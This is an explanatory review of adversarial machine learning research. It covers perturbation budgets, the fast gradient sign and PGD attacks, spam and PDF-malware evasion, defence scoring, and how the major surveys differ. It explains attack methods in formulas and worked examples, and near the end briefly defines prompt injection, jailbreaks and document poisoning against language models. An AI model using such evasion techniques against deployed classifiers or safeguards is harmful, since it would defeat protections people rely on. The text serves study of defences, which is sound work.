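# Adversarial attacks and defences as a research field: the survey literature from 2013 to 2024

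## What are adversarial attacks and defences?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output, usually by changing the input so slightly that a person would not notice. A defence is a method meant to stop such attacks from working. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised a photograph of a panda. The researchers then raised or lowered the image's pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon with high confidence.

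*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that random noise causes far fewer errors than an adversarial change, even when the noise is much larger. So someone has to search for the harmful change, which is why the subject belongs to computer security. It also interests people who are not concerned with attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the failure, but a deliberate search may find it.

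Research grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, although researchers studying spam filters had found a version of it about ten years earlier. Most of the later work concerned images, which also make the definitions easiest to follow.

### The adversarial example and the perturbation budget

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with one value each for red, green and blue, comes to 3,072 of them. Write x for that list, y for the correct label and f(x) for the label that the classifier returns. Carlini and colleagues count an altered input x′ as an adversarial example when two conditions hold:

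D(x, x′) ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ y

Here D measures the distance between two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Many papers also require that the classifier labelled x correctly before the attack, while some ignore y and require only that the label change. The choice affects how many attacks count as successful. If a classifier already mislabels one clean image in ten, the basic definition counts that tenth as successful attacks even if the attacker changes nothing.

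The distance condition is a proxy for the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing, which is much harder to specify. The proxy fails when the budget is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) identified one such case in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An earlier paper had reported 70 per cent accuracy at a budget of ε = 0.7, but an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) can turn any image into a uniform grey that no classifier can identify.

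Three distances recur in the literature. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of values that changed, regardless of how far each one moved. The next example compares two ways of altering the same 3,072-value picture, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

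| Distance | Every value moves by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.03 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L0 | 3,072 | 3 |

The L2 distance can be almost the same for a faint change across the whole picture and a large change to one small spot, while the other two distances separate them widely. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which distance it uses. Real attacks include both kinds of change. Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel a little. They contrast this with an attack on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues, who could change only the pixels on a pair of spectacle frames, but could change those a lot.

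These distances don't measure what a real attacker cares about. Someone disguising malware needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the edit small. Carlini and colleagues concede that this model of attack is "highly limited" but defend it as an exercise with a clear answer. They argue that a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, although withstanding small changes doesn't prove that it would withstand realistic attacks.

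### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, either no experiment can refute the claim or any experiment can. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still covers these three elements, along with the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens, according to the summary in the OECD.AI Policy Navigator (2026).

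The main division by goal is between untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which need one particular wrong label. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because their classifier had a great many classes, and an untargeted attack might only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They chose the class the network rated least likely, so a dog could be labelled an aeroplane. "Targeted" also has a second meaning, which confuses readers who move between research communities. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses it for attacks aimed at particular samples or users, and classes the choice of wrong label separately as "error specificity".

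An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its trained parameters. A black-box attacker relies only on the model's outputs or on a surrogate model. Biggio and Roli place a grey-box attacker between the two. This attacker typically knows the kind of model and the features it uses, but not its training data or parameters, and so gathers similar data to train a surrogate. They also doubt that a "zero knowledge" attacker can know nothing at all about the system. For example, padding a malicious file with code that never runs won't fool a detector that analyses how programs behave, so even a black-box attacker must know roughly what kind of features the detector uses.

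Researchers who want their defences to be believed assume the white-box case. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to depend on a small secret, like a cipher's key, if the defender can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A defence can use fresh random numbers for every input, but not a secret fixed vector added to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

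Capability covers what the attacker can alter, and when. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, for instance by adding mislabelled messages to the data used to train a spam filter. Evasion, which uses adversarial examples, is the main subject here.

### The fast gradient sign method

Training a neural network means computing a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and then adjusting the network's weights to bring the loss down. The gradient tells the trainer which way to adjust each weight. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same machinery in the other direction. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the input to push the loss up:

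1. Run the input x through the network and compute the loss J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the fixed weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value. It shows whether a slight increase in that value would raise the loss or lower it, and how steeply.
3. Throw away the steepness and keep the sign, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the input.

In one line:

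x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

For a targeted attack, compute the loss for the wanted label and subtract the step instead of adding it.

Discarding the steepness is right under an L-infinity budget, because each value has its own limit and changing one by the full amount does not reduce how far the others can change. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other change within the budget would increase it more. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the method does find the worst case. A model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent errors made 99 per cent errors at ε = 0.25. A small neural network of the period misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits from the same collection, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A quarter of the full range is a large change, but the digits are practically black and white and people can still read them easily.

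### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose the picture has 3,072 values and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker moves each value by 8/255, about 0.031, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. One such move shifts the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all of them push the same way:

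3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the model uses a logistic function to turn its score into a probability, a shift of that size can lower the probability of one class from 62 per cent to 38 per cent, which flips the label. Random noise of the same strength would not flip it, because when the signs are chosen at random most of the shifts cancel. The typical total is then about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

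In general, the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. (The 2014 paper gives the perturbation as sign(w), but it must be ε · sign(w) to produce this result. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) includes the ε when it restates the argument.) The formula suggests that larger inputs are easier to attack, but only if the weights do not shrink as the inputs grow.

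The worked example shows how many tiny changes can combine to make a linear model fail, but it does not settle why deep networks fail. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave as one linear function in one region of the input space and as another in the next. The 2014 argument assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false for the networks it examined. The two inputs lay in different regions, and the path from one to the other showed more non-linearity than a path in a random direction.

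### Projected gradient descent

If the loss surface bends, a single long step can overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues saw signs of this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The smallest budget they tried (2 steps on the 255-step scale) let the fast method halve the classifier's accuracy, but then accuracy hardly moved until the budget reached 32, and by 128 the images were unrecognisable to people as well. Their remedy was to take many small steps and to recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues used the same procedure with a random starting point, under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

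xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any input outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. With an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value to its permitted range. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and the budget is 8, its value may range from 92 to 108. With a random start at 103 and a step size of 2, three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection clips to 108. If the gradient has changed sign there, the next step lowers the value to 106. The fast method would have jumped from 100 to 108 and stopped. Implementations also keep every pixel value valid, so that none becomes darker than black. In the version that *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes, the attacker keeps the perturbation that gave the highest loss at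 any step.

PGD can still get stuck on a local peak of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that their search might have missed an isolated higher peak. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. PGD is not guaranteed to succeed on any particular image, so a failed run does not show that the image is safe.

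### Defences and how to score them

Most defences belong to one of four families. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly, so the model minimises a loss that the attacker maximises. Input transformation alters each input before it reaches the model, for example by random resizing and padding, to try to disrupt the perturbation. Detection adds a test that flags suspicious inputs. Certification proves that no change within the budget can alter the output for a given input, though some proofs hold only with a stated probability.

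The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the attack used. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 correctly classified 87.3 per cent of clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the same perturbation budget for each attack, its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. Finding the true worst case usually takes too much computation, so robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

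The same experiments illustrate transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The network's accuracy was 64.2 per cent on seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0 per cent on examples made on the network itself. Examples from a copy trained only on clean images barely reduced the network's accuracy, leaving it at 86.0 per cent. Transferability makes black-box attacks possible, but it varies a great deal with the model used to make the examples.

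Any new attack can lower a defence's score, so it matters how hard the defence's inventors tried to break it. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that running standard attacks at their default settings does not count, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. A new defence may hide the gradients that an attack needs, which is called gradient masking, without removing the adversarial examples. Attackers, in turn, must stay within the limits that the defence is claimed to cover. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger L2 distance may be interesting, but it does not break the defence.

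### Three kinds of survey

Most newcomers meet the field through its surveys because there are so many attacks, defences and reversals. These surveys differ in what they can be trusted for. A narrative survey describes the literature as its authors know it. *Auto-ART* (2026), which proposes a more structured alternative, describes such surveys as summarising papers one after another. That is a little harsh, but the format is easy to recognise in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which gives each of 29 attacks its own subsection. The survey also has a glossary, a taxonomy and comments on strengths and weaknesses. Readers can learn from it how the methods work, but they cannot tell from such a list which papers are missing, or why.

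A systematic review sets its question, search method and criteria for including papers in advance, then extracts the same data from each paper. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers 53 papers on attacks against models that take tables of data as input, and records each paper's year, venue, citation count and application domain. This method is suited to finding out how much work exists and where, but it doesn't correct for weak experiments in the papers it covers.

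The systematisation of knowledge (SoK) paper comes from computer security. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has published SoKs since 2010, after discussions at a 2008 workshop, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, an online catalogue of such papers. The symposium's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions* says they were introduced because the community seemed to be forgetting past work and producing too many incremental results. An SoK must offer a new viewpoint, a convincing new taxonomy, or compelling evidence for or against a long-held belief. The symposium's calls for papers for 2024 and 2027 both warn that surveys without such insights may be rejected without full review. USENIX Security, another leading conference, adds in its 2026 call that an SoK may include new experiments that replicate and compare earlier solutions.

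An SoK can rerun a defence where a narrative survey would quote its paper. This matters because published scores in this field often fall under a better attack. An SoK also needs existing research to work on, and *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes SoKs as structuring research in a relatively mature area. But the symposium's call does not ask for a documented search, so an SoK can leave out relevant papers without the reader knowing, even when it assesses its material more sharply than a systematic review would.

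## When did the field begin, and how fast did it grow?

Surveys date the start of the field to either 2004 or 2013. Many choose 2013, when researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere found that changes too small to see could make deep neural networks misclassify photographs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) uses the 2013 date, at least for deep learning. Others choose 2004, when researchers were working out how spam could get past filters.

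Biggio and Roli call the later starting date a misconception. (They give it as 2014 because their timeline uses the dates of peer-reviewed publication.) They argue that researchers on deep networks then rediscovered much of what earlier researchers already knew. Biggio has a stake in this, since he led a 2013 paper whose priority depends on the answer. But Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) repeat the correction in similar words in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, and cite four works that seem to accept 2014. One of the four citations uses the reference number they give elsewhere to Biggio and Roli, who dispute that date.

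### Spam filters

At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one machine-learning spam filter to defeat another. The attacking filter learned which words to add to a junk message so that the target would let it through. Dalvi and colleagues studied the problem for linear classifiers the same year, and Lowd and Meek followed soon after.

A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Suppose a filter gives "prize" a weight of 2 and blocks any message that scores above 1. A message containing "prize" scores 2, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds three harmless words, such as "meeting", with weights of −0.5 each, the score falls to 0.5 and the message gets through. The spammer can also misspell "prize" so that the filter doesn't recognise it.

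Biggio and Roli explain that in the early attacks, spammers changed the words with the largest weights first, because a message with too many changes becomes hard to read. They were therefore working within something like an L0 budget, a limit on how many values may change. Before 2010, researchers had already proposed countering these attacks by spreading the weights more evenly, so that a spammer had to change more words.

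Real spammers were adapting as well. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images to disrupt the extraction.

By then the subject had its own meetings and terminology. In "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (2006), Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks into those on training and those on a finished model. NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. The 2004 start date is slightly arbitrary, since Biggio and Roli mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake prints made of plastic-like materials.

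### The attack on malware detectors

Early attacks were limited to linear and "convex-inducing" classifiers, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). A convex-inducing classifier splits the possible inputs into two sets, at least one of which has no dents or holes. This left out neural networks and most support vector machines, a type of classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes.

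Some researchers hoped that classifiers with nonlinear decision boundaries would resist attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity made it robust, but said they had no rigorous explanation.

Both men then joined Biggio and others in showing that this was wrong. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues published in 2013, attacked nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient. The detector in their main experiment counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file's structure. From these counts, x, it computes a score g(x), which is negative for files that it considers harmless. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves this problem:

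minimise g(x)  subject to  d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d is the number of added keywords and d_max is its limit. The attacker can only add keywords, because removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt the file. The algorithm takes small steps down the gradient of the score and projects the result back whenever it exceeds the limit. This is essentially projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack on images four years later.

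The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. Support vector machines with curved boundaries took more keywords to evade. The neural networks, which had a single hidden layer, looked much more robust than either type of support vector machine.

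The networks' robustness turned out to be misleading. Their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the attack no direction and it stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to legitimate files:

F(x) = g(x) − λ · p(x)

In this formula, p(x) estimates how common files like x are among the legitimate ones, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. The extra term kept the attack moving through the flat regions, and many more malicious files then got past the networks. Researchers later called this kind of false robustness gradient masking when it appeared in defences.

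Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not have the trained model. This attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on, and used the detector to label them. The attacker then trained a surrogate on the labelled files and attacked the surrogate. Without the resemblance term, this worked only slightly less often than an attack with full knowledge.

The original paper also included a small demonstration on handwritten digits, in which the attack turned a 3 into a 7. Biggio and Roli later described it as the first set of adversarial examples on those digits against nonlinear algorithms, but the paper reports using a linear classifier for the digits, and its nonlinear results come from the PDF files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) claims, with better support, that the PDF results were the first to show that attackers can evade nonlinear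 malware detectors.

### The result in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what networks learn. They first found that a single unit in a network was no easier to interpret than a random combination of units. Their second finding began with an ordinary assumption: if a network recognises an image correctly, it should also recognise an almost identical one. They tested this by looking for the smallest change r that would turn image x into a chosen wrong label l:

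minimise ‖r‖₂  subject to  f(x + r) = l,  with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a substitute, c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with a standard optimisation method called L-BFGS. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises failure to reach the wrong label. The constant c balances the two, and they searched for a suitable value. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the smallest c, but a larger c favours smaller changes, so the search really needs the largest c that still works.)

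According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected obvious changes to the background or the objects, but the changes were almost invisible. On AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier of the time, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labelled the altered pictures illustrated in their paper as ostriches. The team found such changes for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and named the altered images "adversarial examples".

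Their tests on digits also showed how unusual these changes are. When they added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, a network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

The examples also transferred between models. Digits altered to fool one model caused error rates of between 2 and 87 per cent on another, with the highest rate between two linear classifiers. Between two small networks that differed only in the width of their layers, the rate was 6.6 per cent in one direction and 20.3 per cent in the other. Random noise stronger than these alterations caused no errors on either network. Szegedy and colleagues also split the training data in half and found that examples made for a network trained on one half often fooled a network trained on the other. This was the most puzzling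 result, because it meant that the errors were not just accidents of a particular training set.

### How much was a rediscovery?

Both 2013 papers use the gradient to search for a harmful input and test whether it also works on a different model, but they were written to answer different questions.

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Test detectors against an attacker | Understand what networks learn |
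| Search | Most harmless-looking score within a fixed limit | Smallest change that gives a chosen label |
| Models | Support vector machines, small neural networks | Linear classifiers, small networks, AlexNet and a network with about a billion parameters |
| Main data | PDF files | Digits and photographs |
| Transfer tested | Same type of model, different training data | Different designs and different training data |

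Biggio and Roli's charge of rediscovery is strongest for the methods that came after 2013. The PDF paper already contained the repeated, projected gradient step that image researchers later used. It also contained the idea of attacking a surrogate model, which later defeated a defence called distillation. Biggio and colleagues had suggested adding attack samples to the training data, but did not test the idea. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on a small network and got an error rate on ordinary digits of under 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent using a standard training technique.

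The general weakness was not new either, or peculiar to deep networks. In Szegedy and colleagues' own measurements, the most fragile linear classifier got every digit wrong after an average change of 0.062, while two networks with hidden layers needed changes of 0.058 and 0.065. Within a year, Goodfellow and colleagues complained that people were treating the problem as a flaw in deep networks when linear classifiers had it too.

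Szegedy and colleagues found that a change nobody can see could make a highly accurate photograph classifier fail, and that the same altered picture could fool a network trained on different pictures. Spam and malware research had not shown this, and nobody had reason to expect it. The words added to get past a spam filter are visible to anyone, and the earlier malware results might even have suggested that neural networks would be hard to fool, since they had at first looked like the hardest target. Biggio and Roli themselves call the two 2013 findings a "parallel discovery", which is fairer than rediscovery.

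Some researchers who work on deep networks have paid attention to the older branch. Carlini (2018) puts the PDF paper first in a reading list for newcomers.

The two origins also left the field with two ways of measuring an attack. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool a network, which suits a study of how unstable networks are. Biggio and Roli think this gave later researchers the mistaken idea that adversarial changes should be as small as possible. An attacker who may change ten words in a message has no reason to stop at three if further changes make the filter classify it as harmless with more confidence. To evaluate security, Biggio and Roli recommend increasing the permitted change in steps and plotting how accuracy falls.

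### Counting the papers

Most counts of this literature rely on arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers there in two years. Nicholas Carlini, who led the 2019 guide to evaluating defences, kept a list that had passed 1,000 papers by late November 2019. The list had 13,697 papers when it ended in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a successor list. Waseda had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026, bringing the total to 16,503.

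Dividing by the length of each period gives a rough rate:

| Count | Period | Papers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Two years to about 2017 | More than 150 | More than 6 |
| Carlini's list | November 2019 to September 2025 | About 12,700 | About 180 |
| Waseda's continuation | September 2025 to August 2026 | 2,806 | About 240 |

Output grew enormously up to 2025, but the last step is hard to interpret. The figure of 180 papers a month is an average over nearly six years in which output was probably rising. The two earliest counts suggest that researchers were posting about 35 papers a month in 2018 and 2019. If output had then risen in a straight line, it would have had to reach about 330 a month by September 2025 to produce that average. Waseda's lower figure of 240 could therefore mean that output has fallen, or that its selection is stricter. The count for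 August 2026, 226 papers, gives no sign of a new surge.

Figures for individual years are patchier. Zhang counted the attack and defence papers that SoKs cite and found few from before 2016, then rapid growth. The sample includes fewer papers from after 2022, largely because newer papers have had less time to be cited in an SoK. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviewed only 53 papers and found a steady rise from 2018 to 2021, then a plateau. Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024), in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, used the publications database Dimensions and reported fivefold growth between 2018 and 2023, or about 38 per cent a year. Their search term, "adversarial learning", is broad and also covers a way of training image generators that has nothing to do with attacks.

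Machine learning as a whole was growing quickly too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites an analysis by Nesta, a British innovation charity, that used data up to 2019. It found that the number of deep-learning papers on arXiv grew almost sixfold in five years, or about 43 per cent a year. Adversarial research seems to have grown by a similar factor in roughly two years, from about 6 papers a month to about 35, but it started from almost nothing, and the two counts probably used different rules. Saini and colleagues' figure of 38 per cent for the following years is close to the earlier deep-learning rate. The evidence therefore suggests that adversarial research at first grew faster than machine learning as a whole, but it doesn't show that its share of the field has kept rising.

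One estimate of that share comes from *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025). To collect a large number of defences for an experiment, they gathered 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and used a simple classifier to pick out those that might concern adversarial examples. It selected just over 10,000, or about 1 in 60. The collection is too small to include every arXiv paper from those years, so it presumably covers only some subject areas, and the share across the whole archive would be lower. The total is of the same order as Carlini's list, which is mildly reassuring, but the two are not fully independent because Carlini worked on both.

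### What the lists include

None of these lists is a complete count. Carlini described his as unfiltered. Lorenz (2024) keeps a list modelled on Carlini's. He includes papers that focus on adversarial examples or use them extensively, and warns that he can't guarantee he has found them all.

Waseda's list uses a simple classifier that learned from Carlini's 13,697 entries which words mark a relevant paper. It gives each new arXiv paper a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and the list shows every paper that scores at least 40. The list therefore includes some papers that, by the classifier's estimate, probably don't belong. A higher threshold would give a smaller total even if researchers had published exactly the same papers.

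Waseda reports an AUC of 0.998 for the classifier, which means that a randomly chosen relevant paper scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one 99.8 per cent of the time. The classifier can still add many irrelevant papers to the list, because they are far more common than relevant ones. Suppose that 2,000 out of 100,000 new papers belong on the list. If the classifier lets in just 1 per cent of the other 98,000, it adds 980 irrelevant ones. Some of the entries for August 2026 are probably irrelevant. A paper on detecting SQL injection, an old way of attacking websites' databases, scored 73 per cent, and one on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil scored 71 per cent.

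Relying on arXiv also biases the count toward the later starting date. Much of the early work on spam and malware appeared at conferences and in journals, and its authors did not necessarily post it online. Biggio and colleagues put their 2013 paper on arXiv only in 2017, so a chart based on upload dates shows it four years late.

The subject has also widened. In August 2026 Waseda's list still had many papers on altered images, including camouflage clothing meant to hide people from cameras. It also had papers on poisoning the documents that a language model looks up, on prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Tekeste and colleagues treat these as the field's latest stage. All three attack the model through what it reads, usually with no limit on how far that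 may differ from an ordinary input. The list also includes papers on poisoning training data, for instance by switching labels, which doesn't produce an adversarial example under the definition that most image papers use. A count that included only papers on small changes within a stated limit would be lower, and the gap has probably grown as more researchers have turned to language models.

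## What do the major surveys cover, and how reliable are they?

The best-known surveys of the whole field and of computer vision explain attacks well but are less reliable on defences. Sometimes one chapter presents a defence as an improvement while another reports that someone has broken it, so a reader who sees only the first chapter gets the wrong impression.

### The general surveys

Much of the general surveys' structure comes from computer security. Their forerunner, a 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues also called "Adversarial Machine Learning", came out two years before the results on deep networks. Biggio and Roli based their taxonomy on it and on two earlier papers by Barreno and colleagues. This older scheme classifies attacks by whether they target training or a finished model, whether they are aimed at particular samples or at any, and whether they produce wrong outputs, make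 the system unusable or reveal private information.

In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) covered a broader range of topics, including attacks that steal a model or expose its training data. They counted fairness and explanations among the aims of a defence. They picked "seminal and representative works" and acknowledged that they could not cite everything. They also treated the model as one part of a larger system. In a self-driving car, for example, an attacker could interfere when a camera takes a picture, when software turns it into pixel values, when the model recognises a stop sign or when the car brakes.

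They used learning theory to explain how a model can do well in tests and still be easy to attack. Test accuracy is an estimate of how small the model's expected loss is:

r(h) = E[ l(h, x, y) ],  with (x, y) drawn from D

Here h is the model, l is its loss on input x with correct label y, and D is the distribution the data come from. The usual guarantee is that, given enough training data, r will probably be close to the lowest value this type of model can reach. But r is an average, so if one kind of input turns up once in a million cases, the model can get every such input wrong and lose only 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. An attacker can send that kind of input every time, and the guarantee then no longer applies because the inputs don't come from D.

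Papernot and colleagues considered defences less developed than attacks. They argued that there are trade-offs between a model's accuracy, complexity and resistance to attack, and that these may be unavoidable.

Biggio and Roli's survey is mainly a history, and they do not explain how they chose the papers it covers. Biggio, Roli or both helped write or edit about a quarter of its 125 references. That partly reflects how much of the early work they did, but it also means that the survey presents the field from the perspective of researchers in Cagliari, where both work.

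They assess defences in more detail than *SoK* does. They separate reactive defences, which respond to past attacks, from proactive ones, which anticipate future attacks. They divide proactive defences into secure designs and attempts to hide information from the attacker. They are sceptical about hiding information, and they point out that simply retraining a model on simulated attacks has no formal guarantee. They think better of robust optimisation, in which the trainer minimises the loss under the worst permitted change.

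A linear classifier shows how this works. Let its score be w·x + b, and let the correct label y be +1 or −1. As in the earlier linear example, an attacker who can change every input value by ε can push the score in the wrong direction by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the loss function that support vector machines use, the worst case for one input is:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|))

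The trainer can reduce this loss without generating any attacks, because the last term penalises large weights. Biggio and Roli credit Xu and colleagues with establishing the link between robust optimisation and such penalties for linear support vector machines in 2009.

They also describe a limit that no training method can overcome. They and their colleagues altered pictures of household objects in an experiment with the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. Rejecting inputs far from the training data helped only against small changes. After larger changes, the network's internal description of an altered picture matched that of the wrong object, although the picture still didn't look like that object to a person. A classifier that uses those descriptions cannot tell the altered picture from a real picture of the wrong object, so the designer has to change the network's deeper layers.

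### The computer vision surveys

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) is written for readers with only a basic knowledge of deep learning. It covers the papers that Akhtar and Mian considered most influential and interesting, most of them from the previous two years, and they did not claim to be exhaustive. They sorted defences by whether they change the training or the input, change the network itself, or attach an extra model to it. They hoped that the large amount of research in the field would eventually make deep learning safe enough for critical uses.

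Akhtar, Mian and two colleagues published a sequel in 2021, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. They relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers from leading conferences and journals "to ensure authenticity". They identified more than 400 at six venues over three years, equivalent to roughly one in eight of the more than 3,000 papers that had appeared on arXiv since the first survey. They judged adversarial training the most promising defence and saw growing interest in certified defences, but noted that models which resist strong attacks tend to lose accuracy on ordinary images.

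| Survey | Scope | Choice of papers | How it sorts attacks | Verdict on defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Security and privacy of machine learning | Influential and representative works | Stage, access to the model, type of harm | Less developed than attacks; trade-offs may be unavoidable |
| Biggio and Roli | Evasion and poisoning, in security and vision | No stated method | Attacker's goal, knowledge and capability | Anticipate attacks; don't rely on secrecy |
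| Akhtar and Mian | Deep learning in computer vision | Influential and interesting works | Method, then task; access, target and distance in a table | Often broken, but hopeful |
| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | The same, mainly since 2018 | Mainly peer-reviewed papers from leading venues | Early or recent, then method and task | Adversarial training and certification most promising |

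None of the four surveys is a systematic review. The 2021 survey comes closest, since it counts papers found by searching titles for "adversarial", "attack" or "defense" and then checking that the content fitted.

The two vision surveys make seemingly conflicting claims about whether accurate models are easier to attack, but both can be right because they concern different kinds of models. Akhtar and Mian report a study by Rozsa and colleagues that compared eight standard networks and found the more accurate ones generally harder to fool. The sequel associates robustness with lower accuracy in models deliberately made robust.

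### One attack, four labels

The surveys define many of the same terms differently. Suppose an attacker wants a road-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. She knows the network's architecture but not its trained weights or its training images. She collects her own photographs, trains a copy of the network, runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on the copy and submits the resulting image to the real classifier.

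| Survey | Her knowledge | Her choice of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | White-box | Attack on integrity |
| Biggio and Roli | Grey-box | Error-specific |
| Akhtar and Mian | Black-box | Targeted |
| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | Restricted-knowledge white-box | Targeted |

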